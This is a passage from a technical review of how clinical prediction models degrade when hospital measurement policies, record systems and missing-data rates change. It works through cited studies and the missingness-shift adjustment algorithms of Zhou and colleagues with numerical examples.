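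Adaptation also takes computing time. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* (2023) feeds data to the models at a constant speed, so a slow method has fewer samples to adapt to. Developers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate without labels, which Zhao and colleagues found very difficult because each update builds on the last. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that choosing settings without labels can change which method performs best.

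Updating on deployment data also creates two problems for a hospital. A patient's score can depend on which other patients were in the batch, and the model running in June differs from the one staff checked in January.

A frozen model with scheduled retraining avoids both problems, and it can correct errors that no method can detect without labels. Jhawar and Wang construct two deployments with identical input distributions. In one, the frozen model errs on 56% of cases and the adapted model on 25%. In the other, the figures are 21% and 53%. A hospital can't tell which deployment it is in from inputs alone, however many it collects, but it can with a modest number of outcomes.

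A frozen model's error builds up between retrainings. If drift adds half a percentage point of error a month (an invented figure), a model retrained every year averages about 3 points of extra error. Retraining every six months halves that but doubles the work of refitting and checking the model. If a sudden change comes just after a retraining, the harm continues until the next one, unless an alarm prompts the hospital to act sooner.

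Hospitals that learn outcomes within weeks should probably retrain their models. A hospital with 50 admissions a day would take eight months to see the 12,500 cases that adaptation needed to reach its best accuracy on images, and by then it would have thousands of labelled outcomes to retrain on.

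## What a measurement policy is and why deployment brings new ones

Even a freshly retrained model depends on the hospital's measurement policy, the rule or habit that determines what gets into the records. The policy covers which features staff record, when they record them, and what instrument or definition they use. One doctor may order a lactate test for a feverish patient while another doesn't. Nurses may take blood pressure every hour or twice a day. A patient's weight may come from a scale or from the patient's own estimate. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* that "hypertension" can be defined as a blood pressure reading of at least 140/90 or as taking drugs for it.

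### When the policy changes and the patients don't

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, separate the features that a hospital could observe, $X$, from those that it does observe, $X^*$. The vector $O$ has a 1 for each feature that staff measured and a 0 for each that they didn't, so it is the patient's mask. $E$ is the time since the last encounter, and $Y$ is the outcome. We can then split the joint distribution into three factors:

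$$q(X,E,O,Y)=\underbrace{q(X)}_{\text{patients}}\;\underbrace{q(E,O\mid X)}_{\text{policy}}\;\underbrace{q(Y\mid X,E,O)}_{\text{outcomes}}$$

The model receives only $X^*$, which contains a feature's value where $O$ is 1 and a blank where it is 0. Jeanselme and colleagues call it clinical presence shift when the policy changes but the other two factors stay the same. This changes both the distribution of $X^*$ and $q(Y\mid X^*)$, the relation that the model learned, so the observed data undergo covariate shift and concept shift at once.

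We can use invented numbers to illustrate the earlier example of a blood test that doctors order only on suspicion. Suppose 10% of patients have a serious infection, and doctors order a lactate test for those who look feverish or confused. At first they test 80% of the infected patients and 10% of the others. The hospital then tightens its rules for ordering the test to save money, and later adds the test to its admission panel.

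| Policy | Patients tested | Infected among the tested | Infected among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on suspicion | 17% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Stricter rules | 5.8% | 69% | 6.4% |
| Test everyone | 100% | 10% | none untested |

Under the first policy, a patient known only to have a result has a 47% chance of infection, but once everyone gets the test, that chance is only 10%. A moderately high lactate is also more worrying under the first policy, because a larger share of the tested patients are infected.

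The requirement that $q(Y\mid X,E,O)$ stay the same holds here if $X$ includes the fever and confusion that the doctors reacted to. If they also reacted to something outside $X$, such as a patient's grey colour, an order carries information that $X$ lacks, and a new policy changes the outcome factor too. Many real policy changes probably break the requirement in this way.

Deployment is likely to bring measurement policies that were absent from training. Records contain only what someone chose to measure, and those choices vary with place, staffing, cost, guidelines and software. Training data come from few settings, so they cover few of the possible policies. Using a model can also change what staff measure.

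### Records contain what someone chose to measure

Sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, grouped into classes by general health. A class of severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest class.

The choice to order a test can be more informative than its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, having an order for the test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients with an order usually had lower survival, but for 22 tests, including tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, they had higher survival. In a second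 comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests.

White blood cell counts are an example of how this happens. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. At 4 pm, survival was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors mostly see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a bad sign even if the result is normal. The time between tests was just as informative. Survival was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous test, but at least 95% after an abnormal count taken a year or more after the previous test.

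These models were deliberately simple and used one test at a time, so they don't show that a test's timing would predict better than its result in a model with hundreds of features. Agniel and colleagues also did not test what happens when the policy changes. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am so that results were ready for the morning round, a model that had learned to treat that hour as a warning sign could flag ordinary patients as high risk.

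Automatic sensors can also have this problem, though perhaps less than laboratory tests do. Jeanselme and colleagues studied laboratory tests because these are more likely to reflect clinical judgement than semi-automatic readings of vital signs. A bedside monitor records a pulse without anyone ordering it, but someone still decides which patients to connect and how often the system stores a reading. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) found that one blood-pressure item suddenly became more frequent in 2004 in intensive-care records from another Boston hospital.

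A scanner also takes measurements automatically, but only after someone decides to scan the patient. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched them on hospital processes, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The network had apparently learned a good deal about who gets scanned, where and how urgently. So sensors remove some choices about individual measurements but leave others in place.

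### The choices vary and keep changing

Agniel and colleagues list many reasons the same patient might get different tests. Some tests aren't available in the evening or at weekends. Doctors in Western countries generally order more prostate tests than doctors in Asia, and more than a dozen countries have run campaigns against unnecessary testing. When payers offered money for depression screening, new depression-related diagnoses rose sharply.

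Individual staff also differ in how they collect data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* similarly reports that some staff feel uncomfortable asking patients about their social circumstances.

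Measurement policies can change quickly when a disease is new. *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) compared 309 patients admitted to a Chicago hospital before 9 May 2020 with 207 admitted between then and mid-August.

| Blood test | Missing in the earlier group | Missing in the later group |
|---|---|---|
| Ferritin | 7.1% | 17.4% |
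| Lactate dehydrogenase | 16.5% | 27.5% |
| Procalcitonin | 16.8% | 32.9% |
| D-dimer | 40.8% | 27.5% |

Galanter and colleagues suggest that doctors ordered fewer tests for inflammation, such as ferritin, as they became more confident in judging patients without them. Doctors may have ordered more D-dimer tests because D-dimer is a sign of blood clots, which had become a growing concern. These explanations are guesses. The later patients were also about three years younger on average and had higher white cell counts, but such small differences are unlikely to explain why several tests became rarer while another became more common.

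The hospital's own model for predicting death had 11 inputs, including ferritin. Galanter and colleagues did not fill in missing values, because clinicians can't easily do so during patient care. As a result, the model could not make a prediction for 27% of the later patients.

A change in record-keeping can have an even larger effect. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider that had tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19. The provider's records showed a vaccination for only 40.5% of them, although public data put coverage among adults in the region at 75.7% to 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the provider learning of it. If the tested adults were typical of the region, between 59% and 84% of those with no recorded vaccination had been vaccinated.

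Zhou and colleagues then imagine that the provider adds a question about vaccination to its intake form. Suppose that 80% of patients are vaccinated, and that the risk of a severe illness is 2% for them and 10% for everyone else. Before the new form, patients with no recorded vaccination have an average risk of 4.7%, because two thirds of them are vaccinated. Afterwards, if everyone answers truthfully, the patients with no recorded vaccination really are unvaccinated and have a risk of 10%. A model trained on the old records gives them less than half their true risk. (In such records a missing entry looks exactly like a true "no", which makes the change hard to correct.)

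Similar problems occur outside medicine. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in a cell, but the laboratory reads only a tiny proportion of the cell's RNA molecules. Zhou and colleagues note that an active gene can therefore go undetected and enter the data as a zero. If a laboratory starts to read more molecules per cell, it will record fewer zeros for the same kind of cell, and a model trained on the older data may wrongly treat the difference as biological. In surveys, some respondents answer "no" when the truth is "yes", so a change in how interviewers ask the question can alter the data even if the people are the same.

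### How many masks a hospital can produce

Jeanselme and colleagues used records of 21 laboratory tests. If doctors can order or omit each test, there are $2^{21}=2{,}097{,}152$ possible masks. Even if 100,000 encounters all had different masks, they would cover less than 5% of them. It therefore seems almost certain that a model will keep receiving masks that were not in its training data.

This count greatly overstates the problem, because doctors order many tests together in standard panels. In those records, three measurements of red blood cells have the same average count per patient, 1.79 for weekday admissions and 1.72 for weekend ones, probably because the laboratory reports all three from the same sample. In Chicago, five liver tests that doctors commonly order together all went from 3.9% missing to 7.2% missing. If the 21 tests came in seven fixed panels, there would be only 128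 masks, and 100,000 encounters could easily include every one.

Some masks are also much more common than others. If doctors ordered each of the 21 tests independently at 95% of encounters, then after 100,000 encounters only about 1.6% of new ones would have an unseen mask. If the hospital then dropped one test, that share would rise to about 6%.

In this example, most encounters after the change have masks that were present but rare in the training data. The mask in which only the dropped test is missing goes from 1.8% of encounters to 36%. Under the old policy, that mask might have belonged to an unusual group, such as patients who were too ill to give another blood sample or so healthy that the doctor saw no need. Counting unseen masks would miss this change in what the mask indicates about a patient.

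Standard panels therefore weaken the argument from sheer numbers, but they can make a policy change larger. When a hospital changes its admission panel, several features appear or disappear together for every new patient.

### Training data cover few policies

Most public datasets of hospital records come from a single institution, and Jeanselme and colleagues describe the multi-hospital eICU dataset as a rare exception. Most of the intensive-care models that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed relied on two American datasets. Galanter and colleagues looked for published COVID-19 models that they could run in Chicago. Of the 41 papers that met their criteria, only eight described their models well enough and used features that the hospital recorded often enough. All eight models were built on data from Chinese patients.

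A model can still work well in an unfamiliar setting. The best of the eight, a Chinese model that used only age and two blood tests, had an AUROC of 0.89 on the later Chicago patients. The hospital's own model had 0.84, although the difference could easily be due to chance. But the Chinese model could score only 141 of the 207 patients. The other 66 lacked at least one of its tests, so its AUROC doesn't cover them.

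A hospital that trains a model on its own records can still face a new measurement policy, because those records reflect only its past policy. The Chicago changes took place at one hospital within months, and Nestor and colleagues studied a more drastic case at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Public data from this hospital don't include the true dates of care, but the researchers obtained the year for 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012.

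In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the new system used different codes for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. If a model used the raw codes, all the familiar measurements disappeared from its input at once and unfamiliar ones replaced them, even though nurses were still measuring heart rate as before.

Nestor and colleagues retrained their models every year on all earlier records and tested them on the following year. They also tried a version in which experts had grouped the 181 raw codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same feature. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC for predicting death, compared with the first test year.

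| Model | Largest fall with raw codes | Largest fall with grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network built for missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining didn't prevent the fall, because a model trained just before the switch had no training data with the new codes. Most models also recovered slowly, probably because old records still made up most of their training data. GRU-D began to recover after about two years. So local retraining helps with a new policy only once the hospital has collected enough records under it.

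Grouping the codes removed most of the loss, so new names probably caused more of it than changes in care did. The case is extreme but fairly easy to repair because an expert who knows what the codes mean can match them up, though matching can't recover a test that doctors have stopped ordering.

Models are usually tested on these data with training and test patients drawn from a random mix of years, which would have hidden much of the problem. A random forest on raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82 in that test, but averaged 0.76 when the test patients always came from a later year than the training patients.

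### When the instrument or the definition changes

A policy can also change without affecting the mask. If a hospital buys glucose monitors from a new manufacturer, every patient still has a glucose value, but the values may all run a little higher. The notation of Jeanselme and colleagues doesn't cover this, because it treats every recorded value as exact. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues relate a less precise measurement $W$ to a more precise one $X$ by

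$$W=\psi+\theta X+\varepsilon$$

Here $\psi$ is a constant offset, $\theta$ stretches or compresses the scale, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For example, $\theta$ may be below 1 when people report their own weight, because heavier people understate it by more.

Random noise matters because a model gives less weight to a noisier predictor. In linear regression, if $X$ has variance 1 and $\theta$ is 1, the best coefficient for $W$ is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ times the best coefficient for $X$. This factor is 0.8 when the noise variance is 0.25 and 0.2 when it is 4. A model trained at the lower noise level and used at the higher one therefore has a coefficient four times too large, so noise in $W$ changes its predictions too much.

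Luijken and colleagues simulated such changes for logistic regression in 432 scenarios. They measured the AUROC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too close to the average. These are the results for models with one predictor.

| Measurement in deployment | AUROC in training | AUROC in deployment | Calibration slope |
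|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.78 | 2.16 to 3.16 |

More precise measurements improved the ranking of patients but made the predicted risks much too moderate. With a calibration slope of 3.1 and outcomes as common as in these simulations, a patient with a predicted risk of 62% has an actual risk of about 82%. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would conclude that its new instrument had improved the model. It would also miss a constant offset, which leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the average predicted risk too high or too low.

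The effects were smaller in models with two predictors when only one of the measurements changed. Most clinical models have more than two predictors, so a single new instrument will often do less harm than the table suggests.

A follow-up study, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022), examined models that predict the time until an event. Every change in measurement affected average calibration. The ratio of observed to expected values was 1.00 without a change and ranged from 0.89 to 1.19 with one. The AUROC fell from 0.74 without a change to as low as 0.58, mainly because of random noise.

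They also worked through a realistic case, a model that predicts the risk of developing type 2 diabetes within six years. Staff had measured patients' body mass index with scales and tape measures, but in practice it might come from patients' own reports. Using error sizes from earlier studies, the researchers simulated those reports. The AUROC hardly changed, but in the most extreme cases the predicted risks were about 1.5 times the observed ones. (The direction is a little odd, since people who understate their weight should get lower predictions.)

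Because the average predicted risk was only about 1%, they thought the error was unlikely to change clinical decisions. The same error would matter more near a treatment threshold. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, a model that overstated risk by half would lead them to treat patients whose true risk was only 7%.

### When using a model changes what staff measure

Once doctors know that a model uses body weight, they may weigh the patients they are worried about and keep asking the others what they weigh. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues point out that this would make measurements more precise for patients who are likely to have the outcome. In one of their simulations, halving the noise variance for those patients raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.73 but moved the calibration slope to 1.29. Van Calster and colleagues warn that using a model may improve the quality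 of its inputs and so distort its predictions.

A hospital may even change its measurement policy on purpose. Galanter and colleagues recommend using local models to find the tests that are most useful for prediction but ordered too rarely, and considering them when designing standard order sets. That seems sensible, but a model trained on the old orders would then be used under a new policy that it had helped to create.

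None of these papers measured how often a model changes the measurements it depends on, so there is much less evidence for this effect than for changes in staffing, guidelines or software. A hospital could measure the effect fairly easily by checking how often staff order each test the model uses before and after introducing the model, ideally with similar wards that don't use it as a comparison.

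## When missing values look like real zeros

Many records show a zero where a value is missing. A patient whom nobody asked about smoking looks like a non-smoker, and an unreported vaccination looks like no vaccination. Zhou and colleagues developed their theory of missingness shift mainly for such records. The theory shows how badly an old model can fail when the rate of these hidden missing values changes, and how a developer can sometimes correct the model without finding out which values are missing.

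They call the training setting the source and the deployment setting the target. Write $X$ for a patient's true features and $\xi$ for the patient's mask of ones and zeros. The record then contains

$$\tilde X=X\odot\xi$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, so a missing feature becomes zero. In missingness shift, the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of true features and outcomes is the same in source and target, and only the mechanism behind the mask differs. The developer has records with outcomes from the source, but only records without outcomes from the target. The goal is the predictor with the lowest expected squared error on the target's records as they stand, gaps included.

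### When the model can see the mask

Suppose the record marks every gap, so that a model can take the mask as an input. Suppose also that the gaps are random, or depend only on features that staff record for everyone, such as temperature. Call those features $x_c$, and call everything that a given mask leaves visible $x_{\text{seen}}$, which includes $x_c$. Then

$$P(y\mid x_{\text{seen}},\xi)=\frac{P(\xi\mid x_c)\,P(y,x_{\text{seen}})}{P(\xi\mid x_c)\,P(x_{\text{seen}})}=P(y\mid x_{\text{seen}})$$

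The measurement policy enters only through $P(\xi\mid x_c)$, which cancels. The relation between the outcome and the model's inputs is therefore the same in source and target. Only the frequency of each mask and value changes, so this is a covariate shift.

Suppose doctors decide whether to order a lactate test based only on fever, and 40% of feverish patients have a serious infection (an invented figure). If the model's inputs include fever, the test order adds no information about infection. Before anyone reads the result, a feverish patient's chance of infection is 40% however often doctors order the test. In the clinical presence shift that Jeanselme and colleagues describe, the relation between the recorded data and the outcome can change because the decision to measure may depend on values that are themselves missing.

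*Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness* (2025) sets out the three cases that statisticians distinguish. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the data, missing at random if the gaps depend only on observed data, and missing not at random otherwise. The proof covers values missing completely at random and a strict form of missing at random, in which the features that the gaps depend on are never missing. For values missing not at random, the 2025 paper argues that one can't apply importance weighting directly, but that under further assumptions the problem reduces to filling in the missing values. Filling in values also involves a shift, because the method learns from patients whose value is known and then guesses for patients whose value isn't. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) uses importance weights to correct for that shift.

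Even when the covariate-shift result holds, a model with a visible mask can still fail, because it has to learn the unchanged relation from the training data. If every training patient had a lactate result, the model never had to predict the outcome from the other features alone. Reweighting can't help here, just as it couldn't help with group C, because there are no training cases with lactate missing to reweight.

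A developer can sometimes create the missing cases. If the hospital drops the lactate test for everyone, deleting lactate from the old records and refitting the model is enough. But deleting data can't produce results for a test that the old hospital never ran. Even when the masks overlap, methods may do worse in practice than in theory. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (2024) reports that methods that should in theory withstand this kind of shift don't always do so.

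### When the mask is hidden

When the mask is hidden, the risk behind a recorded zero depends on how often staff fail to record things, as it did with vaccinations. Suppose half of all patients smoke, and that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop some illness. If the source misses 20% of the smokers, patients with no recorded smoking have a 13.3% risk. If the target misses 60% of them, that risk is 17.5%. This is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, because the distribution of the records and the risk given a recorded zero both change, so the best predictor for the source differs from the best predictor for the target.

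To get exact results, Zhou and colleagues assume that each feature goes missing at its own constant rate, independently of everything else. They call this underreporting completely at random. Even under this mild-looking assumption an old model can do far worse than no model. One version of their second example has two features:

$$X_1\sim N(0,1),\qquad X_2=-10X_1+\nu_2,\qquad Y=10X_1+X_2+\nu_Y$$

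Both noise terms have variance 1. We can read $X_1$ as the dose of a blood-pressure drug and $X_2$ as the measured pressure, each on a scale where 0 is average. The outcome depends on what the pressure would be without the drug, so the model has to add 10 to the measured pressure for every unit of dose. Substituting the second equation into the third gives $Y=\nu_2+\nu_Y$, which has variance 2. The best model with both features predicts $10X_1+X_2=\nu_2$ and has an expected squared error of 1.

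Now the hospital stops recording doses. The old model receives a zero in place of $X_1$ and predicts $X_2$ alone, so its error is

$$Y-X_2=10X_1+\nu_Y$$

with variance $100+1=101$. Predicting the average outcome for everyone would have an error of 2, so the old model is about 50 times worse than that. It takes the low pressure of heavily treated patients at face value. Larger effects that cancel in the same way would make the ratio as large as one likes.

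A developer would probably notice if a column suddenly contained only zeros. Partial gaps are harder to spot, and the same equations describe their effect.

| Share of doses missing | Error of the old model | Best linear weights on dose and pressure | Error of the best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 and 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 5 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 1.91 |
| All | 101 | none and 0.01 | 1.99 |

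With only 1% of doses missing, the old model does no better than predicting the average, and the best weights are half what they were. This example is extreme because two large effects almost cancel. Most clinical models will be much less fragile, but treatments that mask the condition they treat are fairly common.

The table also suggests how much a visible mask would help. At 10% missing, a model that knew which doses were missing could use the weights 10 and 1 when the dose was recorded and 1/101 of the pressure when it was missing. Its error would be 1.10 instead of 1.91, but it would need training patients with missing doses to learn the 1/101. No single set of linear weights suits both kinds of patient, even though the true relation is linear. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* examines this complication in detail.

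Zhou and colleagues explain the shrinking weights by comparing hidden gaps with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. For linear regression, once each recorded feature has been divided by $1-m_j$, where $m_j$ is its missing rate, the expected loss equals the loss on complete data plus

$$\frac12\sum_j\frac{m_j}{1-m_j}\,\beta_j^2\sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

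This is a ridge penalty whose strength depends on the missing rate. The factor $m_j/(1-m_j)$ is 0.11 at a rate of 10%, 1.5 at 60% and 9 at 90%, so a change in record-keeping acts like a change in the penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and average zero, the division by $1-m_j$ exactly offsets the penalty and the best weights on the recorded features stay the same. The weights change when features carry overlapping information, as the dose and the pressure do.

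### Why the ratio is enough

Records alone don't contain enough information to estimate how much is missing and correct for it. If a field shows smoking for 25% of patients, the data would be the same whether half of the patients smoke and staff miss half of the smokers, or a quarter smoke and staff miss none.

A comparison between source and target gets around this. Let $q_j$ be the true share of patients for whom feature $j$ isn't zero, and let $m_j^s$ and $m_j^t$ be its missing rates in source and target. A recorded non-zero value is always real, so the source shows a share $(1-m_j^s)q_j$ and the target a share $(1-m_j^t)q_j$. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown $q_j$:

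$$\frac{P^t(\tilde X_j\neq0)}{P^s(\tilde X_j\neq0)}=\frac{(1-m_j^t)\,q_j}{(1-m_j^s)\,q_j}=\frac{1-m_j^t}{1-m_j^s}=1-r_j$$

The number $r_j$ is the relative missing rate. In the smoking example, the missing rates are 0.2 in the source and 0.6 in the target, so the data show smoking for 40% of source patients and 20% of target patients. Then $1-r=0.4/0.8=0.5$, so the developer has to delete half of the source's non-zero values at random to imitate the target.

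This gives the right risks as well as the right counts. Out of 100 source patients, 60 have no recorded smoking, and 8 of these fall ill. Deleting the smoking records of half the 40 recorded smokers adds 20 patients to this group, of whom 6 fall ill. The group's risk is then 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, the same as in the target. The same deletion would be correct if only 40% of patients smoked and the source had recorded every smoker. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, the ratios determine the joint distribution of the target's records and outcomes, even though the rates remain unknown. The only condition on the rates is that no feature is missing for everyone in the source.

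They also bound the error in the estimated ratio. With 10,000 patients in each setting and a feature that appears in 40% of source records, the estimate of $r$ is within about 0.06 of the truth with 95% probability. The bound is inversely proportional to the feature's share of records, so it is ten times as wide for a feature that appears in 4% of them. The typical error is smaller than the bound, but estimates for rare features will be poor.

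### Two ways to adjust the model

The simpler algorithm works with any type of model.

1. For each feature, calculate the share of non-zero values in the source and in the target, and set $r_j$ to 1 minus the target share divided by the source share.
2. Check that no $r_j$ is negative. If one is, the method doesn't apply.
3. In every source record, set each non-zero value of feature $j$ to zero with probability $r_j$, independently of the others.
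4. Fit a model to the altered records and their outcomes.

The probability that a value is neither missing in the source nor removed by the extra deletion is $(1-m_j^s)(1-r_j)=1-m_j^t$, so the altered records look like the target's. Deleting each value independently is right only if the real gaps are independent too. If a hospital drops a whole panel of tests, the extra deletion has to remove the panel's results together.

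The check in step 2 rules out any feature that the target records more fully than the source. Suppose the smoking example ran the other way, from 20% recorded to 40%. The developer could still work out the totals by doubling the recorded smokers from 20 to 40 and the ill among them from 6 to 12, then subtracting the extra 20 patients and 6 illnesses from the zeros, which leaves 8 ill out of 60. But nobody could tell which individual zeros to change to ones, so the developer couldn't create an altered dataset to fit a model on.

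Linear regression needs only totals, and Zhou and colleagues give a second algorithm for it that works in both directions.

1. Estimate every $r_j$ as before, but allow negative values.
2. Estimate the matrix $M=\mathbb{E}[\tilde X^{t\top}\tilde X^t]$, the average products of the recorded features, from the target's records.
3. Estimate $M$ again from the source. Multiply the average square of feature $i$ by $1-r_i$, and the average product of features $i$ and $j$ by $(1-r_i)(1-r_j)$, because a product is non-zero only if staff recorded both features.
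4. Average the two estimates, weighting each by its number of records.
5. Calculate the new weights:

$$\beta^t=M^{-1}\left((1-r)\odot\mathbb{E}[\tilde X^{s\top}Y^s]\right)$$

The last factor is the average product of each feature with the outcome in the source, rescaled to the target's recording rate. The preprint has $r$ here instead of $1-r$, but its derivation gives $(1-m^t)/(1-m^s)$, which is $1-r$. The printed version can't be right, because if nothing has changed between source and target, $r$ is zero and every weight would be zero.

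### Tests on simulated gaps

The main simulation has two features that record the same fact, much as an admission form and nurse's notes might both record that a patient smokes. Half of the patients smoke, and the outcome is about 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. In the source, the form records 10% of smokers and the notes record 90%. In the target, these rates are swapped. The table shows the best models' predictions when the outcome has no noise.

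| Smoking noted in | Smokers in source | Smokers in target | Linear model fitted to source | Linear model fitted to target | Best rule of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both places | 9% | 9% | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Form only | 1% | 81% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Notes only | 81% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Neither | 9% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The linear source model relies on the notes and makes little use of the form. In the target, it predicts 0.19 for the 81% of smokers who appear only on the form. Its squared error divided by the variance of the outcome is about 1.23, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone (1.00). This ratio is 0.18 for the linear model fitted to the target.

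The experimental results were close to these calculations. Zhou and colleagues also tested a "confounded" case, in which one feature partly determines the other and the two have opposite effects on the outcome. The "oracle" in the table below is a model trained on labelled target data, which a developer usually lacks.

| Model | Same fact recorded twice | Confounded features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, unadjusted | 1.259 | 1.103 |
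| Linear, adjusted with the formula | 0.186 | 0.209 |
| Linear oracle | 0.178 | 0.206 |
| XGBoost, unadjusted | 0.166 | 0.475 |
| XGBoost oracle | 0.166 | 0.200 |
| Neural network, unadjusted | 0.184 | 0.321 |

(The paper gives the noise in the outcome a variance of 1, but that much noise would keep every error in the column for the twice-recorded fact above 0.8. The experiments must have used far less.)

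The adjustment recovers almost all of the linear model's loss. XGBoost needed no adjustment when the same fact appeared in two places. Because it uses decision trees, it can learn the rule "predict 1 if either place mentions smoking", which a linear model can't express. That rule works equally well in both settings because each leaves 9% of smokers unrecorded in both places. Its expected error is 0.165, almost exactly what XGBoost achieved. This was a lucky result of swapping the two rates. If the target had missed more smokers in both places, the best prediction for a patient with no record of smoking would have changed, and XGBoost would have needed adjusting too.

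In the confounded case, the best rule does change, and the unadjusted XGBoost model had more than twice the error of the adjusted linear model. A flexible model is therefore not a reliable substitute for adjustment.

The gains were smaller on more realistic data. Zhou and colleagues took features from three public datasets (a census, a bank's marketing calls and thyroid patients), generated outcomes as linear functions of them, and deleted values at random. With missing rates up to 90%, the formula cut the linear model's error on the bank data from 0.480 to 0.442, compared with the oracle's 0.433. On the thyroid data, which has only 2,800 records, it cut the error from 0.320 to 0.291, less than halfway to the oracle's 0.251. When the target always had more missing values than the source, deleting more source values lowered XGBoost's error on the bank data from 0.305 to 0.287, matching its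 oracle, but made no difference on the other two datasets. Neural networks improved on all three.

They also tried treating every zero as missing and filling it in with a standard imputation program. In the simulation where the same fact appears twice, this gave an error of 1.002, no better than predicting the average. With all the zeros removed, only ones remain, so the program can only learn to fill in ones. On the bank data, imputation raised XGBoost's error from 0.305 to 0.492. Imputation requires knowing which values are missing, and these records don't show that.

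### A test on two real hospitals

In all of these simulations, the researchers created the gaps at random. Zhou and colleagues also tested the formula on intensive-care records from two hospitals in the eICU database, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. The task was to predict death within 48 hours, which happened to about 10% of patients at each hospital.

| Linear model | AUROC at hospital 1 | Squared error at hospital 1 | AUROC at hospital 2 | Squared error at hospital 2 |
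|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.947 | 0.056 | 0.934 | 0.060 |
| Trained at the other, unadjusted | 0.584 | 0.152 | 0.575 | 0.122 |
| Trained at the other, adjusted | 0.539 | 0.457 | 0.557 | 0.378 |
| Trained at the other, zeros filled in | 0.500 | 0.089 | 0.500 | 0.090 |

Adjustment tripled the squared error. It also lowered AUROC, but the confidence intervals overlap, so that drop could be due to chance. Predicting a 10% risk for every patient would have given a squared error of about 0.09, which is lower than even the unadjusted models' error.

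Zhou and colleagues conclude that imputation did best here, based on its squared error and its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases. That area was about 0.55, compared with 0.14 for the unadjusted models. This conclusion looks wrong. Imputation's AUROC of exactly 0.500 and squared error of 0.09 mean that the model gave essentially every patient the same risk. Such a model has only two points on its precision-recall curve, with precisions of 1 and 0.10. The high score is an artefact of the software joining those points with a straight line, which has an area of 0.55 under it.

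The adjustment failed because the data violated its assumptions, clearly including the assumption that the source and target have the same mix of patients. In hospital 1, 19.4% of patients were in a neurological intensive-care unit, compared with 31.5% in hospital 2. The formula uses only the ratio of these shares, so it treats the difference as if hospital 1 had failed to record many of its neurological patients. Likewise, 14.1% of patients in hospital 1 were African American, compared with 7.1% in hospital 2, so the formula treats hospital 2 as if it had failed to record the ethnicity of half its African American patients. It then rescales the associations with death to correct for these nonexistent recording gaps.

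The gaps that did exist were probably not random either. Three of the most influential features come from monitoring lines inside a patient's blood vessels, and all three were less than half as common in hospital 2. Doctors use such lines mainly for very ill patients, so whether a reading is missing depends on the patient's condition. Each feature records whether a reading fell within a certain range, so a zero can mean either that the pressure was outside that range or that nobody measured it. Patients in these two groups may have very different risks.

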